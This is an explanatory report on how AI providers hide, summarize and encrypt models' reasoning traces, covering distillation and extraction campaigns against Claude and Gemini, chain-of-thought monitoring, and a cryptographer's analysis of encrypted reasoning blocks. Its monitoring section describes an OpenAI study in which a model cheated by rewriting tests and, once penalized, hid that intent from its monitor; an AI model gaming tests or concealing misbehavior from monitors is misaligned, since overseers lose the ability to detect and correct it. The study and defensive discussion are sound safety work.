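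Retrying a request refused as `reasoning_extraction` won't usually help. For some other kinds of refusal, Anthropic recommends another model, and its API can switch to that model automatically. It recommends none for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt. Anthropic also charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, on the grounds that it measures few false positives in this category, but it doesn't publish the figures.

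The insurer can still ask Claude for a short explanation of its answer, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the actions it took, as Anthropic suggests. Even a sensible explanation of a rejected claim may leave out a consideration that appears in the trace. For an account of the reasoning itself, developers should set `display` to `summarized`.

This advice is harder to reconcile with a help page about Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, where Anthropic counts attempts to extract the model's *summarized* thinking among the distillation attacks that its safeguards cover. Distillation means training another model on Claude's outputs. Yet in its developer guide, Anthropic tells customers to request that same summary through a setting. Anthropic may mean attempts to obtain the text through prompts or in bulk, but the page doesn't make clear which requests count as attacks.

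In February 2025, Anthropic suggested a compromise in which the model itself would answer truthfully about its reasoning and perhaps decline some questions. Instead, a separate model now writes the account of the reasoning, and a classifier can decline a question before Claude starts writing.

### Papers that describe Claude's traces as raw

Some research papers published in 2026 still say that Anthropic returns raw reasoning traces. Apart from redacted passages, this was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was partly true of the first Claude 4 models if, as their system card says, most of their traces were short enough to appear in full. It is not true of Anthropic's current API. The company's guide states that the text in a thinking block is never the raw chain of thought, and *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page on how customers must handle these blocks, says that the API returns Claude's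 reasoning steps in encrypted form.

Researchers can easily make this mistake because the field is still called `thinking` and the documentation for one model may not apply to the next.

Summarization can also change the meaning of a result. Suppose a researcher measures how often Claude doubts itself by searching the `thinking` text for phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the count reflects Claude's reasoning. With Opus 4.6, it may mostly reflect the summarizer, which could drop every hesitation as unimportant. The researcher might then report that the newer model is more confident when the only change was that a summarizer wrote the text.

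Readers of such a paper should check the model version and display setting before accepting a claim about Claude's traces. They should be especially careful with data from Claude 4 models, because a collection of their thinking blocks could include both complete short traces and summaries of long ones.

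## Why do providers withhold the raw reasoning?

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published the day it released o1-preview, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning for misbehavior. Anthropic and Google have since written more about hazardous content and rivals who copy their models. Some of these reasons would justify hiding the trace from every customer, while others would justify only filtering it or collapsing it by default.

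### Monitoring and the untrained trace

OpenAI says it wants to use the raw reasoning to monitor its models. If the trace is faithful and legible, the company's staff can "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that it is manipulating a user. For this to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". Without that training, the trace may contain text that breaks the company's own rules, which OpenAI did not want users to see.

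The concern about training comes from how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like its high-scoring attempts, in both the trace and the answer. Suppose a coding model writes in its trace that it will skip the tests, and then skips them. If the grader reads the trace and lowers the score, the model can recover the lost points either by no longer skipping the tests or by skipping them without writing about it, and the score would be the same either way.

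In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and five colleagues tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps catch cheating. They gave a reasoning model partly finished code and told it to make all the unit tests (small automatic checks) pass, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, monitored the work. The trace often revealed the cheating, with phrases such as "Let's hack". GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it read both the trace and the actions than when it saw only the actions.

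The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever its trace set off the monitor. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one trace from training without the penalty, the model described a function that skips every test, then added it to the code. In another from training with the penalty, it discussed possible causes of a bug in a neutral tone, then rewrote a test so that it always passes. The monitor read only the trace, and one that also saw the model's actions might have caught the rewritten test. The experiment shows that penalties can teach a model to hide its intent, but not how much training pressure this would take in commercial models.

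OpenAI later had to study that question because of its own mistake. In May 2026 it disclosed that graders had been able to read the traces during part of the training of several released models. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the trace made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. The models' results on a test of how well a reader can detect misbehavior from the reasoning (monitorability) also stayed fairly constant.

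The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentioned wanting power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to leave out such remarks without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such signs at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't rule this out by calculating the training pressure on the model, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

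These studies support leaving the trace untrained, which doesn't require hiding it. The harm comes from scoring the trace during training, and a customer who reads a finished response doesn't change the model. Some companies have published traces that they did not train in this way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek scored R1-Zero, a research model it released alongside R1, on correct answers and format without directly considering the content of its traces. Anyone can download R1-Zero and read its reasoning. Anthropic likewise showed nearly all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, and had not applied character training to that reasoning.

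Hiding the trace from customers also doesn't keep it out of training. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the system that calculated the model's rewards, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller one. Customers of these models received summaries or empty fields, while Anthropic's own graders had access to the reasoning.

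A better argument for hiding the trace is that showing it could lead companies to train it to look good. AI companies can train on user ratings. If users saw the trace, their ratings would partly reflect how it reads, and someone alarmed by a strange remark might give a good answer a thumbs-down. Training on that rating would push the trace toward user preferences, which OpenAI wants to avoid. Publicity could have a similar effect, because any odd sentence might end up in a screenshot and the company would be tempted to train such sentences away.

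These pressures make hiding the trace a sensible precaution, but a company could also exclude ratings of responses with visible traces from training. OpenAI didn't explain in 2024 why that would be inadequate. In early 2025, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told Reddit users that the company would soon show much more of the reasoning, and that showing all of it was "TBD", according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). Since OpenAI was still undecided about showing all of it, the company probably didn't believe that publishing the trace would make monitoring impossible.

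It is also doubtful that any company leaves the trace completely untrained. OpenAI reports in the 2024 announcement that it taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, but it doesn't explain how this fits with keeping policy training out of the trace. Redwood Research says that training a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that new models may pick up habits from older models whose outputs they train on.

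A reasoning trace can be a poor record even if nobody penalized it in training and the model had no incentive to hide anything. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems where a program could check every reasoning step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities for the problem. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers measured whether each trace was a valid derivation, not whether it caused the answer.

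OpenAI nevertheless gets practical value from the traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The company uses this monitoring alongside safety training, behavioral tests and code review, according to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Monitoring requires OpenAI to have the traces, but not to withhold them from customers. Customers who could read them might report problems that OpenAI's monitors had missed.

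### Competition and distillation

OpenAI mentioned competitive advantage in 2024 but said little about it. Willison took the term to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Musk gave a similar reason for obscuring some of Grok 3's thoughts.

In distillation, a weaker "student" model learns by predicting a stronger "teacher" model's text token by token. If the teacher gives only the answer 21 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the student has almost nothing to learn from and doesn't see the method. A trace that shows each division and remainder gives the student steps it can learn and use on other numbers. On harder problems, the trace also includes failed approaches and the checks that exposed them, which a finished answer usually leaves out.

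Without a reasoning trace to train on, the student model's developer has to find working methods through reinforcement learning, which takes many attempts and a lot of computing power. Researchers already knew that written reasoning was useful training material. In STaR, a 2022 method, a model generated reasoning traces and was then trained on those that led to correct answers.

In February 2026, all three companies accused outsiders of trying to copy their models. The figures are the companies' own claims, and each company has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals.

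Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts and told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the main language of the user's request. Google concluded from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says it recognized the attack in real time and protected the traces. It attributes extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any. The quoted instruction could also have come from an ordinary customer who wanted to read the reasoning in their own language, which OpenAI's summaries let customers do. Google's conclusion therefore depends on the pattern of requests, which outsiders can't examine.

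In a February 12 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defenses (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

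Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it claimed that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It linked the activity to the companies through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says it wanted |
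|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other outputs, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use and agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. The resulting text gives a student model worked steps to learn from, even though it isn't the original trace. Moonshot AI later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. This helps explain why Anthropic's classifier now refuses some requests for reasoning in the answer.

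Hiding the trace makes one valuable kind of training data harder to get, but a determined imitator can still collect others. In the same figures, MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and the abilities it allegedly wanted appear in the code and tool calls that every customer receives. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade outputs against a set of criteria, which gave it scores for reinforcement learning without needing Claude's private reasoning.

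In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations. They said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and listed extracting reasoning among the more advanced tactics. China has rejected such accusations.

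The Chinese company Z.AI had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its own models' reasoning by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Neither model returns its raw reasoning to customers. If the claim is correct, withholding that reasoning didn't stop a rival from using the models to improve its own. Researchers have also shown that summaries alone can help an imitator.

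It is less clear how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Just Security concluded from the February disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains had not come from engineering alone. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, was more cautious in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but thought this was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, she said, but it can't copy a whole model.

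Companies could instead screen their customers and show traces only to those they trust, but the trade in conversation logs weakens this option. Foreign buyers have been purchasing records of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). If ordinary customers could read traces, those logs would include the traces, and checking account holders' identities wouldn't prevent the sale.

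The risk that rivals will train on raw traces is a reason to withhold them from the general public, but not from everyone. Toner describes how an outside auditor could examine sensitive information in a company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor who read traces this way would give rivals nothing to train on. Toner has also warned against using intellectual property as an excuse to keep risk information from governments and the public.

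The US agencies recommend countermeasures that go beyond hiding text. Help Net Security reports that providers can limit how deeply a model reasons for suspected imitators, vary its responses or move their accounts to a weaker model without telling them. A legitimate customer who is wrongly suspected could then get worse answers without knowing why. Toner told senators that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate use as well.

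### Hazardous content

Fear of exposing dangerous information motivated both OpenAI's advice on gpt-oss traces and Anthropic's redactions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also claims in its current guide that summaries offer the full benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", but it doesn't specify there whether misuse means dangerous requests, distillation or both.

The hazard comes partly from the decision not to train the trace. If a company trains only a model's answers to be safe, the trace may remain less safe than the answers. OpenAI reported that o1-preview gave safe responses to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. It published no comparable figure for o1-preview's hidden traces in the announcement, so readers can't tell how much hiding them protected users.

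Hazardous content is a good reason to remove dangerous passages, but most traces are about ordinary work, and hiding a routine algebra solution doesn't make anyone safer. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic redacted flagged passages and left the rest readable. A company might still withhold everything, because one missed passage about a nerve agent could do more harm than thousands of unnecessary redactions. Whether summaries are safer depends on how much hazardous detail the summarizer lets through.

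OpenAI's other worry about gpt-oss is that a trace may reveal a developer's private instructions. This gives the developer a reason to hide the trace from the public, but it can't explain why OpenAI withholds traces from developers who use its API, since they already know their own instructions.

### Readability and speed

Raw traces can be hard to read. In *What is reasoning*, Ronacher describes the traces of open-weight models as long and confusing, and thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

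As with Google's thought summaries, this argument justifies adding a summary but not withholding the original, which an interface could keep behind a button. Users also seem more willing to read unpolished reasoning than the argument suggests, since OpenAI expanded its display after DeepSeek let people read R1's reasoning. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps readers who want those ideas, but it doesn't show which alternatives the model rejected.

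Anthropic's main reason for omitting the thinking text is to save time. When a response streams, the server can send only the signature before the answer. This explains why developers might want the thinking field left empty, but not why they can't have the raw reasoning.

Anthropic could add a setting that returns the raw reasoning to developers willing to wait. Speed is also a weak argument for summaries, because a second model has to write them. Anthropic describes the delay this adds as minimal, but sending the original text would avoid it.

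The table compares each reason with the four designs that providers use in place of the raw trace.

| Reason | Summary | Redaction | Omission | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the trace untrained so that staff can monitor it | Partly: users get text that follows policy, and the trace needs no training | Partly: a filter removes unsuitable passages, and the trace needs no training | No | No |
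| Stop rivals from training on the reasoning | Yes, though rivals can still learn from summaries | No: most of the trace stays readable | Partly: customers can request a summary instead | Yes: the model can resume its reasoning from text that rivals can't read |
| Keep hazardous content from users | Yes, if the summarizer blocks it | Yes | Partly: a requested summary may still contain it | Yes |
| Make the reasoning easier to read | Yes | No | Only for products that show no reasoning | No |
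| Start the answer sooner | No: writing the summary takes time | No | Yes | No |

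## How does encrypted reasoning pass between API calls, and how secure is it?

When a model pauses to use a tool in a stateless call, it resumes its reasoning from the encrypted copy that the customer sends back. Customers who tried to read or alter the encrypted text directly have failed, but until the summer of 2026 some providers accepted unaltered blocks of it in conversations other than the ones they came from.

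### Stateless calls and zero data retention

A language model has no memory of earlier requests, so someone has to store the conversation's text, and the server has to give it to the model with each request. The provider can store it, but many customers don't want their data on another company's servers. A hospital, for example, might sign a zero data retention agreement. Under such an agreement, Anthropic doesn't store data from an extended thinking request after it returns the response, according to *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, the Korean edition of its guide to that feature.

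OpenAI designed its encrypted reasoning for these customers. According to its API reference, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, the encrypted copy lets a conversation continue when the developer has turned storage off or the organization has zero data retention.

The encryption hides the reasoning from the customer, but OpenAI or Anthropic holds the key and decrypts the reasoning whenever the model needs it again. A customer with zero data retention must still trust the provider with the plain text during every call, and the provider promises only not to keep it afterward.

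Anthropic doesn't normally make that promise for its strongest models. According to its *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 require 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorizes a customer to use them without it. Developers who use these models still have to pass the encrypted blocks from call to call, even though Anthropic keeps their data.

### A tool exchange, request by request

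Anthropic illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The developer's program sends the question and a description of a tool called `get_weather`.
2. Claude reasons and decides to use the tool. The response contains a thinking block, with the encrypted trace in its `signature` field, and a block with the tool call. The response ends there.
3. The program runs the tool and gets "20°C, sunny".
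4. The program sends a second request containing the question, the tool description, both of Claude's blocks exactly as they arrived, and the tool's result.
5. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into Claude's input. Claude then writes the answer.

The API labels the tool result as a message from the user, but Anthropic treats everything from the question to the final answer as a single turn by Claude. The thinking block in the second request is therefore the start of an unfinished response. Google's guide for cloud customers, *Thought signatures*, calls Google's version of the block a "save state" and warns that without it the model loses its reasoning while the tool is running.

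The encrypted blocks accumulate as a task gets longer. In one of Google's examples, a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and, if it's delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. Gemini's first response calls a flight-status tool and includes a signature. The program reports that the flight is delayed and leaves at 12 p.m. Gemini's second response calls a booking tool to order a taxi for 10 a.m. and includes another signature. The third request has to include both signatures.

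In an exchange this short, Gemini could easily work out the pickup time again from the visible messages. On a coding task with 50 tool calls, the signatures may hold the only record of why the model rejected an approach, and without them it could try that approach again.

Each provider uses a different name for the encrypted field and puts it in a different place.

| Provider | Field | Location | If the program leaves it out during a tool exchange |
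|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `encrypted_content` | Reasoning item | The model loses the reasoning; OpenAI recommends returning it for better results |
| Anthropic | `signature` | Thinking block | Breaks Anthropic's rule that every thinking block must come back |
| Google | `thought_signature` | First tool call in each step, in Gemini 3 models | Gemini 3 models return an error; Gemini 2.5 models don't require it |

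A program that sends a reasoning item back to OpenAI must include the item's `summary` list, but the list can be empty, as a participant pointed out in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*.

### When a block is missing or altered

If a program omits a required signature from the current turn, Gemini 3 models reject the request with an error that names the tool call missing it. Signatures from earlier turns are optional, according to Google's Gemini API guide, *Thought Signatures*. Beginning with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model uses the reasoning from all earlier turns if the program sends those signatures back. Customers pay for these signatures as input, so Google lets developers remove them from long conversations. Developers who bring in tool calls from another company's model have no Google signatures to send, so Google accepts a placeholder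 but warns that the model will perform worse.

Anthropic forbids developers to edit, reorder or partly remove a run of thinking blocks in Claude's latest message. But when the `thinking` field arrives empty, Anthropic's server ignores any text a program writes there and rebuilds the reasoning from the signature.

Reasoning can also disappear without an error when other software sits between the customer and the provider. Cursor, a code editor, lets people use their own API keys with OpenAI's models. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed* acknowledges that the editor may not use encrypted reasoning in this setup, even when the customer's server returns it correctly, and gives no date for a fix. Affected users would notice only that the model no longer seemed to follow its earlier reasoning.

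Thinking blocks are sometimes rejected because of a fault on the provider's side. On January 23, 2026, Anthropic reported a rise in errors rejecting thinking blocks for invalid signatures. In its incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised customers not to mix requests between its own API and the Amazon and Google cloud platforms that also sell Claude. It announced a fix about two hours later, but blocks that customers had received from one platform earlier that day could still fail on another. Developers can only remove a rejected block, not repair it, so keeping the reasoning in a saved conversation depends on the provider continuing to accept its own blocks.

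### Storing the reasoning at OpenAI

OpenAI also offers a way to avoid passing the reasoning back and forth. If the developer leaves storage on, OpenAI keeps the reasoning on its servers and returns an identifier for the response. The next request includes that identifier in the `previous_response_id` field, and OpenAI retrieves the reasoning. The developer's program has no encrypted block to lose or damage, and no hidden reasoning ends up in the developer's logs.

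This makes the conversation depend on OpenAI's storage, and customers with zero data retention can't use it. Moving a conversation out of that storage can also be hard. In a 2025 forum thread, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer reported that the API wouldn't return an encrypted copy of reasoning it had already stored. The developer therefore couldn't move a conversation to another project halfway through or resume one after 30 days. They also couldn't turn storage off, because the background processing they used didn't support stateless responses.

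### What authenticated encryption protects

Encryption turns readable text into a random-looking string that only someone with the right key can turn back. Encryption alone hides the text but may not reveal whether someone has tampered with the string. Authenticated encryption adds a short code, called a tag, which the provider calculates from the key and the encrypted string. When a customer sends a block back, the provider's server recalculates the tag and rejects the block if the two tags don't match. A customer who changes even one character can't produce a matching tag without the key.

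Tampering would matter even if the customer couldn't read the result. A model treats its earlier reasoning as its own work, so anyone who could rewrite the block could make the model build on reasoning it never produced.

A valid tag shows that a block is intact, but not that it belongs in the conversation where it appears. To detect and reject a block that has been moved, the provider has to include its original context in the check, such as the account, the preceding messages or the model that wrote the reasoning. This is known as binding the block to its context.

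Encryption also doesn't hide the length of the text. A longer trace produces a longer block, so anyone who has the block can estimate how much the model wrote.

### Green's analysis of the blocks

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, began looking at these blocks in May 2026 after an error message mentioned a signature in one of Claude's thinking blocks. He couldn't see why a model's thinking would need one. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) describes about 20 hours of experiments he ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs with the help of AI coding agents.

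He concluded that the core of each block is authenticated ciphertext (encrypted text with a tamper check). The string was longer when the model reasoned more, as an encrypted trace would be, and altering it always produced an error. He thinks OpenAI's blocks for GPT-5.5 follow Fernet, a published format for encrypted messages, though he says his diagram of them is partly a guess.

Anthropic's blocks are more complicated. They have several opaque fields that protect one another, so nobody can change one or replace it with a field from another block. Despite the name `signature`, Green found no sign of a digital signature, which other people can verify but not forge. He also found that the encryption uses 12-byte starting values, which make identical texts produce different strings, and thought they were probably a bit too short. If Anthropic picks these values at random, short ones are more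 likely to repeat under the same key as the number of blocks grows, and a repeat can weaken the encryption. Green didn't report finding any repeats.

Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted an unmodified block from one conversation in another, even under a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks across different models, while Anthropic was more restrictive. If each account had its own key and the server used the key of whoever sent the request, a block from another account would fail to decrypt. Green therefore inferred that each provider probably uses a single key for all its customers.

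The evidence fits a single global key but doesn't prove there is one. A provider could instead use many keys, label each block with the one it needs, and not check who is sending the block. The two designs would look the same from the outside, but a leaked global key would expose everyone's blocks. Green thought this risk might matter most to customers with zero data retention, because one rarely changed key would protect all of their reasoning.

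Green usually saw no effect on the model from an accepted block, but at least one response showed that GPT-5.5 had read a block from another account. He warned developers of chat products to prevent users from inserting blocks into a conversation, since the blocks might make the model behave unpredictably.

Green also found that the amount of reasoning can reveal something about confidential material in a developer's instructions, even if the model never repeats it. Someone who can't see the encrypted blocks may still be able to estimate this amount from how long the model takes to respond. Better encryption wouldn't fix this, because the leak comes from how much the model reasons.

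Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce his results, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either finding but might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green thought this was mostly reasonable, but urged both companies to manage their keys better and stop accepting blocks across conversations and accounts.

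Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that researchers later showed they could defeat the protection at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the providers changed their systems. According to the article, OpenAI says that nobody broke the encryption itself.

### How Anthropic binds blocks to their context

Anthropic had told Green that the issue had no security implications, but the company now treats it as a security problem and has added the kind of checks he recommended. Its documentation describes three restrictions, and which ones apply depends on the model.

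The strictest safeguard is the prefix check, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking. When a program sends a thinking block back, the API checks that everything before it, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages, has not changed since Claude wrote the block. Anthropic says this prevents anyone from taking reasoning that Claude produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile, set. It also describes the check as a defense against distillation.

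In Anthropic's example, the system prompt is "You are a coding agent" and the user asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude reasons briefly, then asks which file the test is in. The thinking block remains valid if the program sends the file name as a new message, but becomes invalid if the program also adds the current time to the system prompt. By default, the API then rejects the whole request. The developer can instead have the API drop the invalid block and every thinking block after it, so that Claude continues with the visible messages but without that reasoning.

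Each block also records the one before it. A program can therefore remove the oldest thinking blocks from a conversation, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones.

On four recent models, account binding allows only the account that produced a block, or one linked to it, to use the reasoning inside. Accounts in the same parent organization are linked automatically. Anthropic says account binding makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to a new account after it bans the old one.

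Anthropic also limits which models can read each reasoning block. Reasoning can generally move to a stronger or newer model but not to a weaker or older one, because Anthropic wants to keep it away from models with weaker safeguards. A developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 on the Claude API keeps the earlier reasoning, but one who switches the other way loses it.

The table shows how these rules apply to blocks on the Claude API.

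| Model that wrote the block | Accounts with the prefix check by default | Bound to an account | Other models in the table that can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes | Each other |
| Fable 5.1 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | No | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | No | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
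| Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Established customers avoid an abrupt change, but coverage is uneven for now.

### The cost to developers

A program that only adds messages to the end of a conversation doesn't need to change. Many programs do more than that, and Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses.

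On a model with the prefix check, three ways that agents edit their requests can cause errors, because each changes something that comes before a thinking block kept in the conversation. Some agents rewrite the system prompt for every request to include the time or the number of tokens left. Others add a reminder after each tool result and delete it from the next request so that reminders don't pile up. Many shorten a long conversation by summarizing the oldest messages and keeping the recent ones word for word.

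Anthropic offers a replacement for each of these. A developer can freeze the system prompt and add new instructions partway through the conversation, use reminders that expire without being deleted, or have Anthropic's servers summarize the older messages. The server's summary doesn't count as an edit because the check applies only to what the developer sent. Developers can still shorten conversations themselves if they replace the whole history with a summary and keep none of the old thinking blocks. Anthropic says this works about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads, but gives no figures in its guide.

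Keeping the earlier text unchanged also makes requests faster and cheaper for customers, because providers can reuse their processing of an unchanged beginning, a feature called prompt caching. An agent that rewrote its system prompt for each request was already giving up this saving.

The change makes more work for developers whose software supports several providers. Most of Anthropic's replacements are beta features specific to its API, so a developer who had one method of trimming conversations for every model now needs a separate one for recent Claude models. Testing is also harder, because a developer with an older account may see no errors on Opus 5.5, then release the software to customers with new accounts, where the same requests fail. Developers who know about the check can avoid this by turning it on for their own account.

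Developers have no good way to delete one message from a conversation and keep the reasoning that came after it. If a customer pastes a medical record into the chat by mistake, for example, removing that message invalidates every later thinking block.

Dropping the reasoning lets the conversation continue, but Claude may have to work things out again, which can significantly increase output tokens. Anthropic recommends dropping it as a temporary measure while developers update their software.

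Switching models is riskier in that it causes no error. Suppose a company sends hard steps to Fable 5.1 and easy ones to Opus 5.5 to save money. At each switch to Opus 5.5, the API drops Fable's reasoning, so Opus 5.5 receives only Fable's messages and tool calls. It might then undo a change whose purpose Fable explained only in its reasoning. The API lists the dropped blocks only if the developer has turned on a beta feature. Without that list, the developer might blame the weaker model for a mistake caused by the missing reasoning. Anthropic still advises developers to keep sending every block, since the API doesn't charge for those it drops and a later switch back to Fable can restore the reasoning.

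### Private information in published logs

Developers often publish logs of their agents' work, for example to report a bug or share a dataset. A careful developer first searches the log for passwords and personal details and deletes them, but this doesn't work for encrypted reasoning. If an agent reasoned about a password it read in a configuration file, the password may be in the encrypted block as well as in the visible text. The developer can't search the block because it is encrypted, and can't remove one line because any change makes the block invalid, so the only way to clean it is to delete the whole block.

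*AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* (Raymond, 2026) reports that researchers examined 6,708 publicly available logs and found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens in the reasoning of real users' agents. In some cases, the user had removed the secret from the ordinary conversation but it remained in the reasoning, so checking the visible text isn't enough. These counts don't measure how often logs contain secrets, since one user can publish many keys.

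Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for account binding, since it helps keep a leaked transcript from exposing its reasoning. Account binding covers only the four models marked in the table, so people who published logs from older models depend on the other protections providers have added.

Those protections stop the provider's servers from revealing the text, but the encrypted blocks remain in every downloaded copy of the log. A provider could make old blocks permanently unreadable by destroying the key, but customers would then lose the reasoning in their saved conversations.

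Since early June 2026, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has also encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives to its subagents, so the session history contains an unreadable string in place of the task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that the encryption still applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra after OpenAI had apparently restored readable instructions for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hadn't explained the change, which could be meant to prevent distillation, protect privacy or both. Developers who want to publish a Codex log can't check whether a delegated task mentions a client's name or a password. OpenAI has been asked in a GitHub bug report to keep a readable copy on the developer's own computer.

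Developers can protect themselves by deleting all encrypted fields before they publish a log. Readers couldn't read those fields anyway, but without them nobody can resume the conversation with its reasoning intact. For logs that are already public, Raymond advises developers to check whether the agent handled any credentials and to change them if necessary. The check has to cover everything the agent had access to during the session, including files that the visible log barely mentions.

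## Do summaries leave out hazardous detail?

Summaries usually leave out hazardous detail, but not always. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that when it tested o3 and o4-mini with requests for forbidden content, about one in twenty summaries of their reasoning broke the company's rules. The models' own answers broke the rules less often. A summary can also pass such a test and still help someone who wants to do harm. A summarizer that removes too much may hide signs that the model itself is misbehaving.

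### Three ways to withhold a passage

A provider can instruct or train the summarizer to leave out dangerous material, block any summary that a classifier flags, or redact the passage and show the reader an encrypted block in its place.

OpenAI writes that its summarizer blocks harmful content, which could mean that it leaves out only the harmful parts or that it withholds the whole summary. OpenAI told eWeek that o3-mini's summaries have the "unsafe" explanations removed, which suggests that the rest remains. Customers can't easily check, because an empty summary could result from a safety block or from one of the faults that developers reported on OpenAI's forum.

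Anthropic claims that its summaries prevent misuse and preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking. These aims conflict when a key idea is dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide which takes priority. The detailed opening lines shown with Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models also seem likely to be Claude's own text. If so, the summarizer could not have removed hazardous detail from them.

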